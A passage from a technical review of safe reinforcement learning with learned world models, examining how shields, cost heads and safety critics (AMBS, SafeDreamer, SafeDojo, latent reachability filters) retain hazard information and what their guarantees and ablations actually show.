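The test results on the generated grids suggest how large this effect is. Thirty unshielded episodes at 33.7 violations each would contain about 1,011 violations in 15,000 steps, or 6.7% of steps. Adding 270 shielded episodes at 4.5 violations each would lower that share to 1.5%. With a perfect shield, the share would be 0.7%, and all the violations would come from the first 30 episodes, when the policy was still poor and visited different states. The algorithm in He et al. keeps all its data, but an agent with limited storage would eventually discard even those examples.

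The shield also gets much less feedback on false alarms than on missed dangers. When it lets a dangerous action through, the resulting violation gives the head a corrective label, but when it blocks a safe action, the agent does something else and no label shows that the block was unnecessary. The head may still improve by generalizing from similar states, or from episodes with the shield off, but mistaken refusals can persist for a long time.

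The printed training algorithm has a related flaw. It sends the replacement action to the environment but stores the action the policy proposed. This may only be a slip in the notation. If the code does the same, however, the world model learns that the blocked action leads to the safe image the replacement produced. That would add to the tendency of world models to predict safe outcomes for failures missing from their training data.

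This loop had little chance to develop in the generated grids, because the shielded agents still recorded about 14,000 violations. The head that produced the low violation rate at test time had therefore been trained on many violations. He and colleagues call these visits to unsafe states a necessary sacrifice, unless pre-training is possible. BPS doesn't need to visit them because it takes its predictions from a simulator, but a violation head trained on its data could reach zero loss by always predicting "safe".

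### Approximate model-based shielding

Looking two steps ahead is enough to avoid a red square but not a danger that takes longer to develop. A robot on a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid has not yet violated a constraint, but it may already be too late to get off. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this example to motivate a longer horizon and tests an extended version of latent shielding on two Atari games. Their *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) developed the method further and gave it its usual abbreviation, AMBS.

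AMBS replaces the yes-or-no violation head with a cost head. The target is 0 for a safe state and a constant $C$ for a violation, and the head can spread its prediction over neighboring steps when the timing is uncertain. The fallback is a second policy, trained inside the world model to minimize cost. The shield imagines 15 steps and then adds the output of a safety critic, which estimates the cost that the task policy would incur later. This extends the look-ahead to 30 steps without accumulating further errors from the dynamics. AMBS trains two critics and takes the lower estimate, so that overestimated costs do not make the shield too cautious.

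AMBS had fewer training violations than unshielded DreamerV3 on each of five Atari games. In KungFuMaster the total fell from 427,476 to 10,936, and in Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, from 73,641 to 40,147. In the driving game Enduro it fell from 167,933 to 132,147, but Rainbow, an agent without a world model, had only 108,000. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also point out that safety and reward were probably aligned in these games. In Seaquest, the shielded agent's best score was 145,550, compared to 4,860 for unshielded DreamerV3.

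The first Atari version needed neither a punishment for interventions nor a gradual introduction of the shield. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) applies the method to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot navigation tasks where the fastest route often crosses a hazard, and adds a different form of punishment. Without it, the task policy kept steering toward the hazard while the fallback policy kept braking. Subtracting predicted costs from the task policy's objective stabilized training, at least in runs of up to 1.5 million frames. On the simplest task, AMBS with this penalty had 9,354 violations, compared to 24,996 for a DreamerV3 agent that adjusts its cost penalty automatically. AMBS's final return was slightly lower (17.3 against 19.2), and the gap in return was wider on a harder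 task.

Based on these totals, AMBS reduces violations, although thousands remain. The shield, the fallback policy and the penalty all contribute to the reduction, so we can't tell from the totals how much of it comes from a change in the latent.

### What the guarantee assumes

AMBS comes with a probabilistic guarantee. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the task policy causes no violation in the next $n$ steps, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $m$ imagined futures without a violation. The shield accepts an action if

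$$\tilde\mu\ge 1-\Delta+\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted estimation error and $\Delta$ is the permitted risk. If $\tilde\mu$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\mu$, then acceptance implies $\mu\ge1-\Delta$. Goodall and Belardinelli set $\Delta=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.09$ and $m=512$ for the Atari games, so at least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe. Even a correct acceptance allows up to a 10% chance of a violation within the horizon.

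The estimate can be wrong because the sample is too small or because the world model predicts the wrong futures, and the constants in the 2024 theorem allow an error of $\epsilon/2$ from each source. Sampling error is easier to handle because more samples reduce it. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from its expected value, limits the chance of overstating safety by more than $\epsilon/2$ to at most $e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}$. With the Atari settings, this bound is about 13% for each decision.

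For the model error, the theorem requires

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\widehat{\mathcal T}(\cdot\mid s)\big]\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $\mathcal T$ gives the true probabilities of the next state under the task policy and $\widehat{\mathcal T}$ gives the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, the two then differ by at most $\epsilon/(2n)$ in the probability of any event one step ahead. Over $n$ steps the errors add up to at most $\epsilon/2$.

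This condition is strict. With $\epsilon=0.09$ and 15 imagined steps, the limit is $0.0081/450=1.8\times10^{-5}$ nats. DreamerV3's KL terms stop producing gradients below 1 nat, which is more than 50,000 times the limit. The remaining losses may lower the divergence further, but the KL terms don't push the model to the accuracy the theorem needs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the shield may work well without meeting it, but then the only evidence for its safety comes from experiments.

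The condition also covers states the agent has never visited. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that it may hold only after sufficient exploration of the entire state space, and suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant part may be enough. But that part includes the transitions that follow dangerous actions, which a working shield keeps out of the data.

For agents that see only images, the theory adds a condition on the latent $b_t$,

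$$p(s_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{\le t})=p(s_t\mid b_t).$$

The theorem assumes that the latent contains as much information about the true state as the full history of observations and actions does. This is a stronger requirement than retaining a single safety predicate, and the theorem does not show that training achieves it. An encoder that omits the maze's block when encoding a visible scene violates the assumption.

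The proof also uses the true labels to check each future, whereas the shield has only the cost head's predictions. The shield counts a future as safe if the discounted sum of predicted costs stays below $\gamma^{T-1}C$, where $T$ is the look-ahead horizon. With the first Atari version's settings, $\gamma=0.999$ and $T=30$, the threshold is about $0.97\,C$. Suppose the dynamics predict a collision correctly, but the cost head outputs only $0.3\,C$ on each of three steps and the critic adds nothing. The sum is about $0.9\,C$, so the shield counts this future as safe. The theorem has no term for this error, nor for errors by the critic or the experts who label the states.

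### Known states and remembered rules

In 2026, the same line of research moved in two directions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the learned latent state. Its shield receives the system's actual state with some sensor noise, and the designer defines the safe region with explicit bounds and obstacles. Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, predict the next state and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The designer must also supply a backup controller and a region that the system never leaves under that controller. The shield accepts an action only if, with high probability, the backup controller could then return the system to that region without a violation.

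This method needs no violation head, because the shield can use the state and the obstacles to compute whether a constraint holds. But someone has to provide the state. In the maze, the designer would have to give the shield the block's position, which a camera-based system has to find for itself.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) returns to the recurrent world model and extends the cost head to rules about sequences of events. One of its rules for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Two identical images can then need different labels if the pickup happened 5 steps ago in one and 30 steps ago in the other. An automaton with 31 states can express this rule. In small environments with finitely many states, RECREG gives the agent the automaton's current state. The image-based version, tested on Seaquest, does not. Instead, the cost head's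 gradient flows back through the recurrent network so that the latent can learn to track the rule.

The case for joint training is much stronger here than on the grid with red squares. Reconstruction does little to train the encoder to retain the time since the pickup, except through visible clues such as the oxygen level. The cost label does train it to retain that information, which is available in the history of observations.

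In Seaquest, RECREG earned higher returns than AMBS and a DreamerV3 agent with a cost penalty, and it kept the violation rate low over five runs. But these results don't show whether the latent encodes the number of steps since the last pickup. An agent that surfaces soon after every pickup obeys the rule without counting to 30, and because it no longer surfaces late, it stops producing the examples from which a cost head could learn the limit. One could train a probe to predict the step count from the latent, and compare its accuracy on latents trained with and without the cost gradient.

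The guarantee still depends on accurate dynamics. For small environments with finitely many states, Goodall and Belardinelli prove how much data is enough for the shield to learn the transition probabilities. Their bound requires the agent to try every action in every state, including dangerous actions, a number of times that grows with $(H^*/\epsilon')^2|S|$, where $H^*$ is the horizon, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error and $|S|$ the number of states. For 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this factor alone is 100 million.

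## SafeDreamer: a cost head and what its ablations show

A shield lets the policy pursue reward and intervenes when a predicted future looks unsafe. Predicted cost can also go into the objective, so the agent looks for behavior that stays under a cost limit. Two systems from 2022 did this with learned latents before SafeDreamer.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, an agent built on the recurrent state-space model. LAMBDA keeps a probability distribution over the model's weights, draws five sets of weights from it and simulates the future with each. It trains the policy on the highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about danger. On six Safety Gym tasks with camera images, it was the only agent tested that met the cost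 limit every time. However, the limit was a loose one, a total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, and LAMBDA averaged 16.3. All five futures also start from the same latent, so the pessimism accounts for disagreement about what happens next but not for an obstacle that the encoder left out of that latent.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão et al., 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which adds a cost term to the loss of a different latent model. The stated aim is to include safety information in the latent. A safety critic then learns the expected future cost of each action from the recorded costs.

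SafeDreamer applies the same idea to DreamerV3 and aims for a cost of almost zero.

### The loss, term by term

With $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$ as the latent state, Huang and colleagues train the world model to minimize

$$\sum_t\Big(0.1\,\mathrm{KL}[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)]+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t]-\ln O(o_t\mid s_t)-\ln R(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln C(c_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

The first two terms are DreamerV3's representation and dynamics losses, with the dynamics loss at half its earlier weight. The other three are the losses for reconstructing the observation $o_t$, predicting the reward $r_t$ and predicting the cost $c_t$, each with its own coefficient, set to 1.

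Even with equal coefficients, these three terms influence the encoder unequally. The observation term sums errors over thousands of pixel values, while the cost term covers one number that is usually 0. As the entropy calculation above showed, learning to predict a rare label can reduce the loss only slightly.

The stochastic state $z_t$ consists of 48 variables, each with 48 possible values, so it can carry up to $48\ln 48\approx186$ nats per step. That is more than enough for the yes-or-no cost label itself, which takes at most 0.69 nats.

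The cost term is also the only loss term that uses cost labels to train the encoder. The policy and the critics take the latent as input, but their losses update only their own weights.

### The cost critic and the cost return

The cost head covers one step at a time. For dangers beyond the end of an imagined trajectory, SafeDreamer has a safety critic, $V_c$, as AMBS does. The two combine in the cost return, which the model computes backward from the last imagined step $H$:

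$$C^\lambda(s_t)=C(s_t)+\gamma\big((1-\lambda)V_c(s_{t+1})+\lambda\,C^\lambda(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad C^\lambda(s_H)=V_c(s_H).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the imagined steps and how much on the critic. At $\lambda=1$ the estimate uses the critic only at the end of the trajectory, and at $\lambda=0$ it uses the critic after a single step. Huang and colleagues use $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.997$. If the cost head predicts a collision 13 steps ahead, the collision's direct weight in the return is $(0.95\times0.997)^{13}\approx0.49$, compared with 0.96 under the discount alone. The critic has to supply the difference, so if it misses the collision, the collision gets only about half its discounted weight.

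The critic trains on these returns, computed along imagined trajectories. Most returns are near zero and a few are large, so the critic predicts them on a compressed scale, $\ln(1+x)$ for a return $x\ge0$, and outputs probabilities for a set of fixed values instead of a single number.

The costs in the critic's training targets all come from the cost head's predictions, not from recorded data. If the head doesn't predict cost for a kind of collision, the critic never learns to predict it either. Safe SLAC's critic is less exposed to this error because its targets include the cost that the environment returned. Both critics still depend on the latent to distinguish the situations that lead to those costs.

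### Searching for a safe plan

The first version of SafeDreamer plans before every action. Huang and colleagues call this online safety-reward planning (OSRP). It uses the constrained cross-entropy method, a search that samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them:

1. The planner starts with a Gaussian distribution over sequences of 15 actions and draws 500 sequences. In tasks without images, a policy trained only for reward proposes 25 more.
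2. The world model imagines the outcome of each sequence. The planner adds up the predicted costs over the 15 steps and scales the sum to a whole episode, $\hat J=\frac{L}{H}\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t)$, where $L$ is the episode length.
3. A sequence counts as safe if $\hat J<b$, where $b$ is the cost limit.
4. If too few sequences are safe, the planner ranks all of them by lowest cost and ignores reward. Otherwise it discards the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by reward.
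5. It fits a new Gaussian to the top-ranked sequences and repeats the process, six rounds in all. The agent then executes the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution.

In the maze, the planner would discard pushes that the model predicts will end against the block and choose the fastest one left. This works only if the latent encodes the block when planning begins, because all 500 imagined futures start from that latent.

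### Why the limit is 2 and not zero

Huang and colleagues aim for zero cost but set the cost limit to $b=2$ for the camera tasks, because a learned cost model rarely outputs exactly zero, even in a completely safe state. With a limit of zero, no sequence would pass step 3, so the planner would always rank by cost and never pursue the goal.

The limit of 2 is stricter than it looks, because with $L=1{,}000$ and $H=15$ the predicted costs over the whole plan must sum to less than $2\times15/1{,}000=0.03$. A single step with a predicted cost of 1 gives $\hat J\approx67$, so the limit leaves room for the small positive outputs of an imperfect head but not for an occasional collision. If the timing is uncertain and the head predicts a cost of 0.3 on each of three steps, the plan would pass the threshold in AMBS, as calculated above, but here its total of 0.9 is 30 times the allowed sum.

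In the tasks where the agent receives a vector of measurements instead of images, the planner doesn't use the cost head. It decodes the predicted latent into an observation and applies a fixed rule to compute the cost. The rule returns exactly zero if the decoded measurements place the robot clear of every hazard, so Huang and colleagues can set the cost limit to zero. The printed test against this limit is a strict inequality, which a total cost of zero would fail, so the code presumably accepts equality. Planning in these tasks depends on the hazard information that the decoder can recover from the latent.

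### Two versions with a Lagrange multiplier

A 15-step plan can look safe although it ends just before a collision. OSRP-Lag addresses this by changing the ranking of the safe sequences from reward alone to

$$J^R-\lambda_p J^C,$$

where $J^C$ is the cost return $C^\lambda$, including the critic's estimate. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_p$ is the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. Instead of fixing it in advance, the algorithm adjusts it after each episode according to the real cost, raising it if the cost was above the limit or had increased since the last episode. The price can't exceed 0.1, and an episode that goes over the limit by a single unit is enough to reach that cap. The critic therefore has only a modest say in the ranking, and the test in step 3 remains the main safeguard.

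Searching through hundreds of sequences before each action is slow. BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) moves the work into training. It trains a policy on imagined trajectories and subtracts a penalty when the predicted cost return exceeds the limit. With $\Delta=C^\lambda-b$, the penalty is

$$\lambda_p\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,$$

and the multiplier becomes $\lambda_p+\mu\Delta$ after each update. If this value would be negative, the multiplier becomes zero and the penalty no longer depends on $\Delta$. At run time the policy acts directly, without a search.

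BSRP-Lag computes $\Delta$ from predicted costs, so if the cost head misses a kind of collision, neither the penalty nor the multiplier responds, however often the robot crashes that way. OSRP-Lag's multiplier does respond because it tracks real episode costs. But a higher multiplier only puts more weight on a prediction that still omits the collision, so the agent becomes more cautious around the hazards it already recognizes.

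### Results on camera tasks

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five vision tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A robot drives to a series of targets in three tasks, presses buttons among moving obstacles in one, and pushes a box in the other. It has front and rear cameras, so it can see hazards behind it. Each agent trained for 2 million steps per run, over five runs. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower cost.

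LAMBDA and Safe SLAC also learn to predict cost from a latent, so having a cost head cannot explain the difference. SafeDreamer has a newer world model, and it also applies a stricter cost limit. All the agents had a nominal limit of 2, but LAMBDA's formula compares the limit with the average of the cost returns over the imagined steps, whereas BSRP-Lag uses their sum. With 15 steps, a sum below 2 means an average below 0.13. Going by the printed formulas, SafeDreamer trained against a limit about 15 times tighter, which would lower its cost even with an identical latent.

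SafeDreamer compares BSRP-Lag with DreamerV3, which ignores cost, on two racing tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent sees its car from above and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skids. BSRP-Lag's average cost was 0.04 per episode, against 580.1 for DreamerV3, and its reward was nearly the same (763.1 against 775.1). In FormulaOne, where the agent has to avoid barriers and fences, BSRP-Lag's cost was 0.43 against 56.36, but its reward was also lower (25.3 against 32.2).

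These large reductions show that the latent contained enough information to avoid most of the costs in these tasks, but they don't show how that information got there. Skidding depends on speed and steering, which the model needs anyway to predict the next image. Comparing SafeDreamer with DreamerV3 doesn't isolate the effect of the cost loss either, because DreamerV3 lacks both a cost loss in its world model and any incentive to avoid costs.

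In the driving simulator MetaDrive, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten trials with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 14.1 for an agent that had the cost built into its reward. The road was the same in training and testing, and only the other vehicles' positions changed. The networks could therefore store the road's course in their weights, as with the fixed grid in latent shielding, but they had to infer the positions of other vehicles from observations.

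The choice of planner also mattered. On the button task, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it replans as the obstacles move. On the pushing task, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly, which the online search had trouble discovering. Huang and colleagues also ran the search on the real simulator, without a learned model or critic. Even with perfect predictions for 15 steps, this agent struggled to stay safe on the button task. They attribute this to the missing critic, although the agent also had fewer sequences to choose from (150 instead of 500). A latent that retains every obstacle would not solve this problem if the planner planned only 15 steps ahead.

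### Removing the reconstruction loss

The most informative ablation for retention removed the reconstruction term from the world model's loss on SafetyPointGoal1, the easier of two tasks in which a simple robot drives to targets. The cost head remained, and its gradient still reached the encoder. Reward rose more slowly than with the reconstruction term, and cost did not fall.

Cost did not fall in this run, which suggests that predicting cost is not enough by itself to make the encoder keep information about the hazards. The amount of feedback may explain why the results for reward and cost differed. The reward in this task is dense. It depends at every step on whether the agent has moved closer to the target, so the reward head has a steady signal from which the encoder can learn where the target is. The cost is zero on most steps, and without image reconstruction it was apparently too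 weak a signal to train the encoder on the hazards.

The result supports the view that much of the safety information in SafeDreamer's latent came from reconstruction. Huang and colleagues interpret it similarly but cautiously, as a correlation between how well the model reconstructs observations and how well it predicts cost. One would expect this from the pixel arithmetic in a task with large, clearly visible hazards.

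Other explanations are possible. Reconstruction also trains the dynamics, since the prior learns to predict whatever the encoder puts into $z_t$. Without reconstruction, the encoder might still register a hazard in front of the robot while the model fails to predict how the hazard approaches. The cost head might also have failed to extract information that the latent contained. The ablation measured the cost of the agent's behavior, which any of these failures would raise. A probe for the hazards' positions on the frozen latent could distinguish the first explanation from the others, but the paper doesn't include one.

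The more serious gap is a missing run. The reconstruction loss and the cost gradient can both shape the latent here, and each can be on or off.

| | Cost gradient reaches the encoder | Cost gradient cut |
|---|---|---|
| With reconstruction | Cost fell to nearly zero | Not run |
| Without reconstruction | Cost did not fall | Not run |

The experiment in the top right cell would show what joint training adds. It only requires replacing $C(c_t\mid s_t)$ with $C(c_t\mid\mathrm{sg}(s_t))$ in the loss. The head would still learn to predict cost and the planner would still use its predictions, but the encoder would receive no cost gradient. If this agent were as safe as the full system, that gradient would have contributed little to the latent. Hafner and colleagues had already run this kind of experiment for reward.

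I guess the difference would be small on SafetyPointGoal1 and larger where the hazard is hard to see. The published ablation can't show whether the cost gradient adds nothing or refines a latent that reconstruction has already made useful.

### A larger state and heavier weights

Huang and colleagues varied the size of $z_t$ on SafetyPointGoal2, which has more obstacles, and found that larger states reduced cost more. Even a very small state can hold the cost label, so the extra room must have helped in some other way. A crowded scene has more positions to encode, and a small state may lose some of them, in which case a larger state helps by retaining more. But enlarging $z_t$ also gives the networks that read and predict it more weights, which may improve the predictions even if the smaller state held the same obstacles.

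Another experiment changed the weight of unsafe steps in the cost loss, on SafetyPointGoal1 for 1 million steps and on SafetyPointGoal2 for 2 million. LAMBDA, by As and colleagues, had used such a weight because an agent records fewer unsafe steps as it learns. The effect varied in SafeDreamer, and Huang and colleagues say only that a higher weight might help reduce the cost. They advise tuning it for each environment.

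Even a clear benefit would not have been evidence of better retention, because class weights also inflate the predicted cost. With a weight of 10, a latent where 1 in 1,000 steps is unsafe gets a prediction of about 0.0099 instead of 0.001, so the policy keeps farther away from hazards even though the latent contains the same information. Lowering the cost limit should have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that it brought the cost closer to zero on both tasks and tended to reduce the reward on SafetyPointGoal1.

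A set of video predictions comes closest to showing directly what the latent contains. The world model receives 25 frames and then predicts 45 more from the planned actions alone. In the published examples, the predicted frames show the robot steering around obstacles, so the latent retained those obstacles for three times the length of a plan. In one example, the model predicts crates that had not been visible before. If they were absent from the first 25 frames, the model must have generated them from typical layouts, and a convincing image of a crate would not show that the latent had retained one. Like the decoded frames in He and colleagues' comparison, the examples come without an error measure.

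### SafeDojo: a separate head on a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) adds the safety head to a much larger world model and drops joint training. The agent is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains inside Wan 2.2, a video generator that the developers fine-tuned to predict what a robot arm's camera will show after a given series of actions. The video model has 14 billion parameters and the safety head has 1 million.

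The developers train the head on stored latents, so its gradient can't reach the encoder. They don't train the encoder on robot data either, because fine-tuning changes only the part of the video model that predicts future latents. In this report's terms, the head is a post-hoc classifier.

This head's task is also easier than that of SafeDreamer's head in one respect and harder in another. It is easier because the input preserves the layout of the scene in a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 48 channels for each of two time slots, or 24,576 numbers. An encoder trained to reproduce whole videos is unlikely to discard information about an obstacle on the table. The task is harder because the head must predict contact before the arm moves. It takes the current latent and the next eight actions and outputs a probability of contact for each action. SafeDreamer's head only has to detect a cost when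 it occurs, because the imagined trajectory supplies the predicted future states.

The training data for each of four task groups consisted of 1,500 simulated runs, half of which included a collision. On held-out data, the head's AUC was between 91.3% and 97.0% with latents that the video model had generated itself. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe step scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, and guessing would give 50%. A classifier can therefore predict contact quite well from latents learned without safety labels. This is better evidence than SafeDreamer's ablations that latents can retain safety-relevant information without a cost gradient, at least when the encoder preserves most of the image and the obstacle is clearly visible.

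An ablation on one task indicates that the head also affects behavior. Without it, the share of runs in which the robot finished the task and touched no obstacle fell from 48% to 38%. The share was 36% when the evaluation used only the predicted future latents, without the present latent and the actions. The developers conclude that predicted future states alone contain too little information for a reliable assessment. Adding the predicted latents to the usual inputs gave 50%, but the robot finished the task slightly less often (58% against 60%). The developers suspect that accumulated prediction errors made the evaluation noisier.

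The policy results are weaker when obstacles are in new places. In training, obstacles were always near the target object. With that placement, *SafeDojo* reports safe success in 53.25% of runs, 8.25 percentage points ahead of SafeVLA, an agent that learns from costs without a world model. With obstacles farther from the target but in the arm's path, the lead shrank to 0.12 points (49.62% against 49.50%). The head may have learned which movements are dangerous in the training layouts without learning to check where the obstacle is. The head could equally have worked well while the policy failed to adapt. The paper breaks down the head's AUC by task group but not by obstacle placement, so we can't tell which happened.

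On real robot arms, the system finished 35 of 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 of 50 for SafeVLA. The developers had recorded no collisions on the real robots, so every unsafe example the head learned from came from simulation. The labels record only whether contact occurred, and *SafeDojo* acknowledges that they don't capture how hard the arm hit something or how narrowly it missed.

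## Safety critics and latent safety filters: predicting future failure

A cost head that is correct at every step can still warn too late. Take a car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. It is heading for the center of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. To get past, it has to start turning at a distance from the center of at least

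$$\sqrt{(0.8+0.5)^2-0.8^2}\approx1.02\ \text{m}.$$

Once a car driving toward an obstacle is less than 0.52 m from its edge, it will crash whatever it does. Driving that distance takes about half a second, or ten time steps of 0.05 seconds. All ten steps have the label "safe" because the car isn't touching anything yet.

A safety critic should give these ten steps a bad value because its target is future failure. Logging software can record a crash but not the moment when the crash became unavoidable, so training has to infer that moment from the recorded crashes and the states that each action leads to.

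### Estimating the probability of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a safety critic that estimates the probability of a future failure. They point out that ordinary supervised learning could fit the label of a single time step, but that a probability over many future steps needs a Bellman equation, which defines the value of one step through the value of the next:

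$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the policy's next action. A failure raises the value of the step before it, and repeated updates extend this increase to earlier steps, shrinking it by a factor of $\gamma$ each time step. With $\gamma=0.9$, a failure that is certain to occur ten steps ahead gives a value of only $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$.

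The agent first practices where failures are tolerable, for example in a simulator. On a new task, the critic blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a five-fingered hand, this approach led to substantially fewer failures than standard methods.

The critic's estimate depends on the policy that acts afterwards. If some of the data come from an unsafe early policy, the critic can rate a safe action as dangerous because a crash followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already restricts the policy. SafeDreamer's cost critic also depends on the policy, since it predicts cost under the agent's current one. A high estimate can therefore mean that failure is unavoidable or only that the current policy would lead to it.

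Two papers from 2021 developed the idea further. *Recovery RL* added a second policy that takes over when the estimated risk is too high, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trained the critic to err on the side of overestimating risk.

### The value of the best possible effort

Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability, a method from control theory, removes the dependence on the current policy. It starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to an obstacle's edge. If $f(s,a)$ is the next state, the value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation

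$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the lowest margin that the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from $s$ onward. If $V(s)$ is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. The minimum ensures that a good state later on cannot cancel an earlier crash, as it could in a sum. Written for single actions, with $s'=f(s,a)$, the equation becomes

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

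*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) calls a network that learns this function an HJ safety critic.

The classical method needs the true state, a model of the dynamics and a hand-written margin function. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces these with a latent state, a world model and a failure classifier, respectively. The paper's motivating example is a robot arm that lifts an open bag of candy. Spilled candy is easy to detect in a camera image, but it is hard to write a formula for the bag positions from which candy will spill.

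The classifier $\ell_\mu$, with weights $\mu$, outputs a number for each latent. Let $z_i^+$ be the latents of observations labeled safe and $z_j^-$ those of observations labeled as failures. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_i\max\big(0,\delta-\ell_\mu(z_i^+)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_j\max\big(0,\delta+\ell_\mu(z_j^-)\big),$$

with $\delta>0$. A safe latent adds nothing to the loss once its output is at least $\delta$, and a failed one adds nothing once its output is at most $-\delta$. With $\delta=0$, a classifier that always outputs 0 would have a perfect score. If a safe and a failed scene share a latent, their two terms before averaging sum to at least $2\delta$ for any output, whereas separate latents allow both to be zero.

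The loss averages over each class separately, which has the same effect as the balanced class weights discussed earlier. It doesn't train $\ell_\mu$ to measure distance, so a ball 5 cm from the block and one 50 cm away can both have the output $\delta$. The critic has to learn which of them can still stop.

### A three-step example

Suppose the ball in the maze is rolling toward the block, and the latent distinguishes four situations:

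- In A, the ball is rolling slowly at some distance, and $\ell=1$. A push leads to B, and braking leads to S.
- In B, it is rolling too fast to stop in time, and $\ell=0.5$. Every action leads to C.
- In C, it is touching the block and stays there, and $\ell=-1$.
- In S, it has stopped at a safe distance and can stay there, and $\ell=1$.

Working backward from contact gives

$$V(C)=-1,\qquad V(B)=\min\{0.5,-1\}=-1,$$

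$$Q(A,\text{push})=\min\{1,-1\}=-1,\qquad Q(A,\text{brake})=\min\{1,1\}=1.$$

$V(A)=1$ because the ball can still brake. In state B, the classifier's output is positive because no failure has occurred yet, but the critic's value is already $-1$.

At run time, the simplest filter lets the task policy act while $V(z)>0$ and otherwise switches to the safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. In this example it switches too late, because it allows the push in A, where $V(A)=1$, and no action helps in B. The simple switch works better when the value falls gradually. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter with a threshold above zero that the user can set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the world model to predict the latent that the proposed action leads to, and checks the value there. This filter would block the push in A, because $V(B)=-1$.

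For training, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount, which guarantees that the equation has a single solution:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell_\mu(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell_\mu(z),\ \max_a\mathbb E\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the value of B becomes $0.05-0.9=-0.85$ and the value of the push in A becomes $0.1-0.765=-0.665$. Both signs are still correct, but they can flip over longer delays. If a crash is unavoidable in $k$ steps and the margin is 1 until then, the value is $1-2\gamma^k$, which at $\gamma=0.9$ is positive when the crash is seven or more steps away. The car ten steps from the obstacle would have a value of 0.30 and be classified as safe. The discount therefore has to be close to 1, and Agrawal and colleagues raise it from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

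The expectation in the equation matters when the latent has lost information. Suppose the latent in A omits the block, which is in the way in one of ten such scenes. A world model that has learned this frequency predicts contact after a tenth of the pushes. The average value is then $0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times1=0.8$, so the filter accepts the push in all ten scenes. Nakamura and colleagues note that one could replace the average with a measure of risk or with the worst of several samples. The filter would then tend to refuse the push in all ten scenes, including the nine where the corridor is empty.

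### A car, cluttered objects and an open bag

Nakamura and colleagues' first test used the car from the beginning of this section. They recorded 2,000 runs of up to 100 steps with random steering. The world model, of the recurrent type used in Dreamer, received the car's heading and a 128-by-128-pixel camera image, and a script used the car's true position to label each observation. The critic then learned entirely from imagined runs, so this stage needed no further crashes. Each imagined run began with the latent of a recorded observation, because an arbitrary starting vector might not correspond to any real scene. It ended after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift too far from the data.

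The task is simple enough to compare the latent critic with both the true unsafe set, which a numerical solver can compute on a grid, and a second critic that learns from the true state with the same algorithm. Any gap between the two critics comes from the learned world model. The latent critic nearly matched the second critic. It reached an F1 score of 0.984, where F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases found, and 1 is perfect.

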